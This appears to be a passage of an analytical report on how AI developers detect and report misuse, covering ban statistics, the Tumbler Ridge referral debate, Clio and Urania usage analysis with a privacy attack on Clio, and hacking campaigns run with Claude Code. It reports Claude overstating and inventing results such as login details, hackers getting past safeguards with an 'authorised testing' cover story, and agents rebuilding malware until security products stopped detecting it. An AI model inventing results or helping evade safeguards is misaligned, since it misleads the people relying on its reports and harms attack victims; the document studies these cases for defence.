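| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The jump in 2026 doesn't show that misuse grew eightfold. One person can open many accounts, and a developer that gets better at detecting misuse will ban more accounts even if the amount of misuse stays the same. Anthropic also describes the figure differently now. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy, while the 2026 page also mentions breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. The total may therefore include people whose only violation was living in an unsupported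 country, and it doesn't separate them from criminals.

Appeals allow a rough estimate of how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been banned wrongly. Among users who did appeal, about 11% succeeded. If wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal than others, and Anthropic judges appeals correctly, the share of wrongful bans lies between those two figures, which means between 42,000 and about 1.2 million accounts. The success rate was more than three times as high as in the previous half-year, which suggests that the additional bans were less accurate, although Anthropic may have become more lenient on appeals.

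OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for banned accounts. It does show that OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, covering 126,226 pieces of content, in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material and passes them to the police. Neither number is a count of offenders. OpenAI says that it may send several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports.

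Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the same period. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse material, and 193 concerned other dangers such as grooming. (These categories leave 254 reports unaccounted for.) A year earlier, Anthropic had counted 613 pieces of content, not reports, and mentioned only hash matching. The increase therefore partly reflects broader detection and perhaps a different way of counting.

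OpenAI's larger number is also hard to interpret because ChatGPT has many more users than Claude. Neither company's figures can show what share of its users seek such material.

Human review limits how much of this material a company can handle. OpenAI released a new image classifier in November 2026 and said that in early internal tests it cut the number of images people had to review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result.

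### When developers tell the police

The police can ask a developer for a user's data, or the developer can approach the police first. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI hands over data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it recorded 146 government requests for conversation content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests.

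Deciding whether to go to the police unasked is harder, because no court has examined the evidence. In 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to intend harm to others and might refer them to the police if the danger was imminent. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* treated the statement as a revelation that the company was reading users' chats. A few months later, the company faced the opposite criticism.

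On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (Global News, 2026) reports that she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

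Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources. According to that report, an automated system flagged the shooter's descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. The company judged that the account did not meet its standard of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

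OpenAI defended its high threshold by arguing that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families, and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Both concerns are valid, since most people who write about violence never commit any. But the company judged the risk from the chats alone, and the police had information it lacked. Castanet reports that officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report that looked inconclusive to OpenAI might have meant more to the police. It is unknown whether they would have acted on it or prevented the attack.

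In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, maintained that reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning in June 2025. She added that the company had since relaxed its criteria with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. She said it could now refer a user who had not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, and would have reported this account under the new criteria.

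O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, OpenAI was already using broader criteria while the June case remained closed under the old ones. Her letter doesn't mention any review of earlier bans. Such a review seems an obvious step whenever a company changes its threshold, at least for the few cases its staff had found difficult the first time.

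OpenAI also disclosed in the letter that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after her name became public. It promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and to periodically reassess the violence thresholds in its automated systems.

The dispute continued after these promises. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police. In September, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province had sued the company for failing to notify the authorities. The province filed the case in California and also claims, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026),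 that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised. The French news report *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* says the province wants the company to pay for rebuilding the school and for mental health services, and to publish the chat logs.

The logs matter because the two sides describe the conversations differently. OpenAI says its reviewers saw no imminent plan, while the province alleges that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the killings. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers an American journalist's findings from some of the chats, including that the shooter had learned from ChatGPT how to get around its safeguards. A court judging the June 2025 decision would need to know which conversations the reviewers had read by then and which, if any, took place later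 on the second account.

OpenAI has since reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. But *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much difference the new criteria made, nor can they tell from the total how many referrals were justified. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told Britain's Southport Inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgements and that the process has improved since the attack, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. The report would be more informative if it included how often police found a real danger.

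### What a threat report contains

A threat report has to explain who was responsible, what they did, how the model helped and what resulted. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI divides its account of the romance scam into sections headed "actor", "behavior", "completions" (the model's output) and "impact". By August, the company had changed the two middle headings to "AI activity" and "non-AI activity", which makes it easier to see how much of an operation depended on the model. Under these headings, the scammers' chatbot and translations would be AI activity, while the advertising that brought in victims would be mostly non-AI activity.

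Outcomes are the hardest part to establish. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI published these figures but warned that it could not verify them, since they came mainly from the scammers. Workers who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate. In a second scam, the operators posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money. The FBI and a law firm they impersonated had issued public alerts, which are good independent evidence that the scam existed but don't confirm how much individual victims lost.

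Anthropic's reports on hacking give more technical detail. Its account of the Russian espionage case describes how the hackers used AI at each stage, from researching targets to keeping hidden access to the victims' accounts. It also names the malware and provides technical indicators. Anthropic separately estimates uplift, or how much more harm the model enabled, which is useful because hackers can use a model throughout an operation without making the operation much more harmful.

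Neither company gives confidence as a number. Readers have to infer it from words such as "likely", "suspected" and "consistent with", which apply to particular claims. In a single report, a company can be certain that an account wrote a set of fraudulent messages, fairly confident about the country the account came from, and unsure whether anyone lost money.

### How the publishers compare

OpenAI has published more often than Anthropic in 2026, with collections of cases in February and June and the single Russian case in August. Anthropic published three reports in 2025 and then nothing comparable until September 2026. That report covered cases it had disrupted since December, so some were about nine months old when the public learned of them. Anthropic can close accounts and alert partners before it publishes, so the delay mainly affects people who rely on the public reports, including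 small companies and researchers without private contacts at Anthropic.

OpenAI's February report concentrates on scams, influence operations and attempts to target individuals. Anthropic's September report is broader, covering hacking, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. Anthropic describes victims by type, such as "an airline", instead of naming them. OpenAI reproduces some of the scammers' documents with details redacted. Both companies summarise users' conversations instead of publishing them in full. This protects victims and avoids teaching readers the methods, but outsiders have to trust the company's reading of the evidence.

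Google and Microsoft approach misuse as security companies as well as AI developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of Gemini and of tools that Google doesn't make. A company with this wider view can find a known spy who sends a model only ordinary requests, as Microsoft's 2024 leads to OpenAI showed. OpenAI and Anthropic can see users' conversations with their models, which can reveal an actor nobody was tracking.

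All four companies report mainly on misuse of models that they make or sell, so they only occasionally show what people do with models from Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers. OpenAI learned of one such case only because the ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. The status reports described influence operations with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and mentioned that the operators ran AI models, most of them Chinese, on their own systems.

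## How can usage be studied without people reading conversations?

Companies choose which cases go into a threat report, so the reports can't show what most people do with a model or how common misuse is. Finding that out takes a large sample of ordinary conversations. Many users would object to a company's staff reading them, and staff could read only a tiny share of the millions of messages sent every day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's alternative, in which AI models read the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, though outside researchers still call it Clio.

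### How Clio groups conversations

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small Claude model reads each one and extracts "facets", attributes such as the language, the number of turns or what the user wanted. The model has instructions to describe the request in at most two sentences, leave out names, places and other proper nouns, and assume neither good nor bad faith. For the man with the bank emails, the summary might be that the user asked for a message in the style of a bank's security notice.

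Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words. Clio groups the embeddings with a standard algorithm called k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among them and assigns each summary to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. There can be many thousands of groups, but Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because knowing it would help abusers work out how much they could do before their activity formed its own group.

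A larger Claude model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each group. It reads 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the title captures what sets the group apart. Claude also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so staff can start from a few dozen broad subjects and work down to narrow ones.

Clio protects privacy in several steps. Its models are instructed to omit private details both when they summarise a conversation and when they describe a group of conversations. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information, including details that would identify a person, small business or village.

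Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. In a sample of a million conversations from October 2024, they found that web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%.

### How accurate are the groups?

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without being given the subjects, then assigned each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

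Clio was less accurate, at 84%, on a second set, which contained 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects such as drug manufacturing. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about harmful topics, which may have affected both the analysis and the quality of the test conversations. Some of the harmful subjects also overlapped. Even so, these subjects matter most for studying misuse, and sorting conversations into 18 broad categories is easier than finding a small, unfamiliar kind of abuse among thousands of groups.

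People also checked some of the steps on real conversations. They judged 93 of 100 random summaries accurate and 98 of 100 summaries of conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The usual mistake was to leave out some of the requests in a long conversation, in which case the model tended to keep the more harmful ones. This helps catch misuse but could make it look more common than it is.

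To test how well Clio protects privacy, the researchers had a model score text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody), with 3 or more counted as acceptable. In a test of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations failed, as did about 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final group descriptions scored below 4. The scoring model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. These results are good evidence that Clio seldom reveals private details by accident, but nobody in the test tried to make it reveal them.

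### How Anthropic uses Clio against misuse

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio for safety work that keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that the research version gives employees no access to raw conversations. Safety runs also cover some API traffic but exclude certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

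Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes how staff look for groups of conversations whose titles suggest a violation, such as "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails", then examine individual accounts in the group and decide whether to act. When it introduced Clio, Anthropic did not let the tool's results trigger enforcement automatically, which is sensible because a group can contain innocent users. In manual checks, an average of 3% of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong there, though many of these were borderline.

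Clio is most useful when each conversation looks harmless and the abuse is visible only in the pattern across conversations. In September 2024, it found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the usage policy, but further investigation showed that a network of automated accounts was producing spam to manipulate search results. Anthropic removed the network. Clio also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and a set of accounts that used one elaborate prompt to produce sexual role-play. A search for matching text would have missed several of these operations because of how they worded their requests.

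Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect. After releasing its computer-use feature in October 2024, it ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, and used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations related to US politics and Clio to group them. Many of the groups were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy forbids. This was much milder than the sophisticated disinformation Anthropic had worried about, though it includes only what the company found on its own service.

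Clio can also help find a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but where they disagreed about a group, one of them was probably wrong.

The classifiers flagged many conversations in some groups with low concern ratings, including job seekers improving their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. But they often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These comparisons can suggest ways to improve a classifier,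 but they don't give its true error rates, because the concern ratings also come from a model.

### What a minimum group size hides

Suppose Clio drops every group with fewer than 50 accounts (an invented number). A spam network with 400 accounts asks for hundreds of versions of the same advertisement. These conversations form their own group, which passes the minimum, so an analyst sees it. If a lone user asks for help planning an attack, the analyst doesn't see the request, however dangerous it is, because one account can't make a group of 50.

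The man with the bank emails falls between these cases because he asked for four hundred versions but used only three accounts. If his conversations form their own group, Clio drops it for having too few accounts. If they are placed in a larger group about business correspondence, that group is kept, but its title describes only the broader topic.

Removing the minimum, as Anthropic does for safety work, would reveal the man's group to authorised staff. It would help much less with the lone user, because k-means puts every conversation in some group. If his request joins a group of 1,000, it has only a 5% chance of being among the 50 summaries Claude reads before writing the title, and even then the other 49 would probably determine the title. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". A classifier that scores each conversation separately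 suits that task better.

Sampling can hide larger operations too. Suppose Clio samples one conversation in ten and each of the 400 spam accounts has held just one. About 40 accounts will appear in the sample, too few to meet the minimum. If each account has held ten, about 260 will appear. An abuser can stay hidden by holding only a few conversations on each account, so even if none of the groups shows misuse, an analyst can't conclude that there is none.

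### Stronger guarantees and what they cost

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions and on several imperfect checks catching each other's mistakes. OpenAI used a more restrictive design for *How People Use ChatGPT*, its September 2025 study. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), an automated tool first removed personal details, then five classifiers labeled each conversation from fixed lists, the longest of which had 333 labels. OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users.

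Fixed labels make private details less likely to appear in the results, because the results are counts instead of freely written descriptions. But they can reveal misuse only if someone has included a label for it. OpenAI's design would be a reasonable way to track a known kind of fraud over time, but a poor way to discover a new kind.

Neither design comes with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does. It requires that the published results be almost as likely to come out the same way whether or not any one conversation is in the data, so that nobody can learn much about that conversation from them. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E,

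Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, the conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 10, it can make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee gives little protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

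The procedure has to be random because exact rules can reveal information about individuals. If a group appeared in the results only when it had at least 50 accounts, someone who already knew of 49 members could tell from its appearance that another person had joined. Adding a small random number to the count before applying the minimum makes this inference unreliable.

At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania, a differentially private system for the same kind of analysis as Clio. Urania adds randomness when it chooses the centre of each group of conversations and when it counts the group's members. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds randomness to each group's keyword counts too, and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes the group's description from those keywords alone, so it can't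 copy a private detail from a conversation.

The researchers tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its results with those of a simplified copy of Clio. The table gives the share of the copy's topics that Urania also found. Each ε value is the total for grouping, counting and choosing keywords, and building the keyword list adds another 1.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability (e^ε) | Share of topics found |
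|---|---|---|---|
| No added randomness | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 16 | 8.9 million | 72% |
| Low | 13 | 440,000 | 46% |
| Medium | 7 | 1,100 | 27% |
| High | 4 | 55 | 8% |

Even the setting with the weakest privacy guarantee lost more than a quarter of the topics, and the strictest lost almost all of them. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the grouping step, which places its centres badly when it adds a lot of randomness. Counting does much less damage. At the setting they used for group sizes, the chance of a random error larger than five is below 1%, and an error of that size hardly matters for a network of 400 accounts.

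The descriptions Urania produced were reasonably good. A judge model preferred them to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, though it gave both low marks when it scored them separately. Missing topics are a bigger problem. Between the very low and low settings, Urania lost only 11% of its groups but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which kinds. Rarer topics seem likely to disappear first, in which case misuse will often be among them.

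Urania also protects each conversation separately, so its guarantee is weaker for people with more conversations in the data. For someone with ten conversations, an ε of 4 guarantees only as much as an ε of 40 would for someone with one. Liu and colleagues leave protection for all of a user's conversations together to future work.

Google has nevertheless used the method on real users. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), published in November, applies it to conversations in which people asked Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to make or edit pictures. Other researchers are trying to reduce the loss of detail. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer method and considers five existing ones with strict guarantees, including Urania.

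### Can private facts leak from a summary?

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. They imagined an attacker who knows a few facts about someone, such as age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn that person's illness. The attacker holds conversations with the chatbot, written so that Clio will group them with the target's conversation and reveal details it is supposed to leave out. These planted conversations also bring the group up to Clio's minimum size.

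The researchers mixed artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker could decline to guess when the summaries weren't clear enough. When the copy of Clio ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, the attacker named an illness in 65% of cases and was nearly always right. When it ran on Claude models, as the real Clio does, the attacker named an illness in only 17% of cases, but every guess was correct.

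The attack succeeded less often with more data. In a further test with Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms identified the illness in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations, but in only 2% among 100,000. The real Clio handles even larger samples, so 2% is a better guide to the risk than the 65% in the paper's summary. But 2% would still be a serious failure for a system that is supposed to reveal nothing about individuals.

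Across all the models tested, the attacker had extracted the illness from 163 group descriptions, and the final privacy check passed every one. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, often because they contained no names or places. But age, sex and symptoms can together identify someone even if none of them does alone.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With ε at 25, the attacker's guesses were right in about half of cases or fewer, compared with all of them for Clio in the same test. With ε at 50, they were right between 58% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Differential privacy therefore helped, but only at settings where it also removes a lot of detail. (Kairouz works at Google and helped to develop Urania.)

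When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, it argued in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the attack is possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. Anthropic reveals the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations. Enough planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic, then get past automated checks and staff, who read every group description before release.

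Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details of a study in advance, and that criminals already run automated accounts on a very large scale. They also showed that an attacker could disguise the stolen fact as an innocent request, which would make human review less effective.

Anthropic has the stronger argument for now, mainly because of sampling. The experiments always included the target's conversation in the data, whereas if Anthropic samples one conversation in a thousand, any given conversation has a 99.9% chance of being left out. An attacker can't change that by planting more conversations. The researchers' copy of Clio also set a minimum only for conversations, while Anthropic requires a minimum number of accounts as well. These differences suggest that the attack is expensive and unlikely to work against a particular person,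 but they don't show that the summaries are safe once the target's conversation is in the sample. Clio's own privacy test can't show that either.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside audit, giving a team at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the group descriptions it was about to publish. The team couldn't identify any users, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording had carried over into the description. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result. The audit is reassuring about those descriptions, but the team worked only from finished results and didn't test whether planted conversations could change them.

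### What aggregate studies show about misuse

The audit was part of a trial in which outsiders designed their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes the three teams that took part, from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team received descriptions and counts of conversation groups, drawn from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. None set out to study misuse. The Stanford team, for example, studied how people divide work with Claude and found that people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations.

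Misuse appeared in the results anyway, including groups of conversations in which people sought guidance on prohibited activities. Anthropic shared most of these groups with the researchers and has since published them. It held back descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. In each study, it altered or removed less than 5% of the groups, covering less than 5% of the conversations. That figure doesn't measure misuse, because Anthropic left most of the misuse in and also looked for privacy and quality problems.

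Counting the remaining misuse groups wouldn't give a reliable rate either. Anthropic warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The instructions for naming groups tell Claude not to hesitate to describe harmful subjects, and to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This makes sense for a safety investigator who will check the accounts, but a researcher who can't see the conversations has no way to correct for this bias.

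The wording of a question can cause a similar error. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each, however trivial. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to first use a separate classifier to select the conversations worth examining. It removed one set of Oxford's results because it suspected a badly phrased question had produced misleading groups.

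The samples also leave out many places where misuse might occur. They exclude business and API customers. METR's sample of programming conversations came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data, and someone using Claude to write malware has an obvious reason not to agree.

A better estimate of misuse would need a random sample that includes API traffic, a question that allows for harmless answers, and people checking some of the conversations to measure the errors. Anthropic has done each of these in some form, but the public studies don't combine them. Checking for errors requires authorised staff to read a few conversations, which the research version of Clio is designed to avoid.

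### Is aggregate analysis still surveillance?

A user may feel watched even if no person reads their messages. A model has to read conversations about bankruptcy or illness to find out that many people ask about them, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less because of it. They also note that a description of a group can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members.

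Clio's developers defend it partly by saying that it collects little information and reveals even less. Staff see summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves, only a few people can use the safety version, and Clio doesn't support analysis by location. The developers also argue that the public needs to know how people use AI, and that publishing the method and its findings is better than running such a system in secret. They consulted civil society groups before publication and made some changes as a result. Users may also benefit directly if Clio helps a developer stop flagging their CVs.

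These arguments are fairly strong for the research version, which exposes much less than having employees read a sample of conversations and gives the public information that only the developers would otherwise have. They are weaker for the safety version, which exists partly to find people and close their accounts. The two uses also overlap, because when a research study turns up violations, Anthropic routinely passes the aggregate results to its Safeguards team. The team can't identify anyone from those results alone, but it can use them to decide what to look for.

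Differential privacy wouldn't answer the objection that the company collects and analyses the conversations at all, because it only limits what outsiders can learn from published results. Liu and colleagues say that Urania doesn't address the risks of storing so much data in one place.

The civil society groups also raised the question of government access to data. A government can already ask a developer for the conversations of a named suspect. If the developer has a system that sorts conversations by subject and can trace a group of them to accounts, the government could also ask for the names of everyone who had discussed a subject, such as a protest or an abortion. Anthropic's limits on staff access protect users from curious employees, but they wouldn't by themselves allow Anthropic to refuse a valid court order. Deleting the link between groups and accounts would protect users more,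 but Anthropic could no longer use the groups to find and ban a spam network.

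## What do the reports show about hacking?

In OpenAI's and Microsoft's 2024 reports, state-backed hackers often wanted only ordinary help from a chatbot, such as translations. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing hackers who used models to break into networks and sort the stolen data, sometimes letting them run for days with little supervision. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results.

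### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. Claude Code is an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, in this case by writing and running commands on a computer. The criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

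Claude Code searched thousands of systems for a way in, collected login details and helped the criminal move through the victims' networks. It also rewrote malicious software to avoid detection. It used the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and drafted ransom notes to match. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking victims out of their files, as traditional ransomware does.

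The criminal set the aims and gave Claude a file of preferred methods, with a cover story about authorised security testing. Within those instructions, Claude decided how to enter networks and which data to take. Anthropic closed the accounts and began building a classifier to detect this kind of activity. It doesn't report whether any victim paid.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it assesses with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored actor. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and used Claude Code to carry out 80–90% of the intrusion work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Only a few of the attempts succeeded.

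The hackers connected Claude Code to common open-source security tools. Claude could then look for weaknesses, exploit them, and search the stolen data for anything valuable. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have login details that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

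### Why researchers doubted the espionage report

Some security researchers called Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 "made up" or accused the company of exaggerating, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", or rules written to suit their own companies, were manipulating him. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

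Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on, because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and the attackers had used standard techniques that security products could already detect. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop, a security news site, that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, shared some of the concerns about transparency but gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks.

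Klein's reply is reasonable for defence, because the partners could search their own systems, but it gave everyone else nothing to check. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases.

Other critics doubted that Claude could have done so much of the work. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises their argument that AI agents still needed human help to complete tasks with many steps. They also thought that agents were little better at automating attacks than hacking tools that had existed for decades.

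The doubt about long tasks has since weakened, because Google, without relying on Anthropic's logs, found agents doing this kind of work in 2026. The 80–90% figure is still hard to interpret, because it depends on what one counts. Suppose a model runs 900 commands while a person makes five decisions about whom to attack and when to proceed. The model has performed over 99% of the actions, but the attack could not have happened without the person's decisions. A high share is therefore good evidence that the hackers saved labour, but much weaker evidence that the model could have run the campaign alone.

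### The cases Anthropic published in September 2026

The hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report range from a Russian espionage group to a lone activist. All of them used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking on Fable or Mythos.

The Russian group, GTG-20006, mainly targeted Ukrainian and European governments, armed forces and drone manufacturers. Claude researched the targets, built and carried out campaigns that tricked people into giving up access, and ran commands inside victims' systems. It also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group took email records from at least eight organisations, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

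People chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions. The agents did much of the routine work, including maintaining the group's malicious software. When a security product detected one of the programs, agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it.

A new detection normally gives defenders time while attackers rebuild their tools. Anthropic argues that attackers can now, "at least in theory", rebuild faster than defenders can respond. It gives no figures for how often the rebuilt programs escaped detection or for how long.

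GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding valuable data with a stolen password, and let it study the system, write the necessary programs and keep trying. The criminals chose what to pursue, reviewed the results and tried to make money from the data.

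One criminal broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of access credentials for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another intrusion, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom.

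GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who probably lived in Changsha, in central China. They targeted about fifty organisations. They stole students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The group also used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and write exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular flaw. In one month, one automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that attackers find before the software's maker can fix them. The hackers confirmed several flaws in their own laboratory, and some of the work continued while they were away. They built the system, reviewed what it found and took part directly in some intrusions, all against victims in China.

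CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes this operation to two Chinese undergraduates. The two students were part of a larger group, and at least one already had relevant training. That student had interned at a security company and was being considered for an offensive hacking job at another, so the article's attribution could give the false impression that beginners ran the operation.

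The lone activist, GTG-50029, may be a better example of how much one person can do with AI. The activist, a French speaker, targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. The activist worked with Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw that worked on at least four websites. Claude also helped the activist build a search engine for tens of millions of leaked and stolen records, so others could look up people connected with a political movement. The activist used stolen access keys throughout the campaign.

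Another criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

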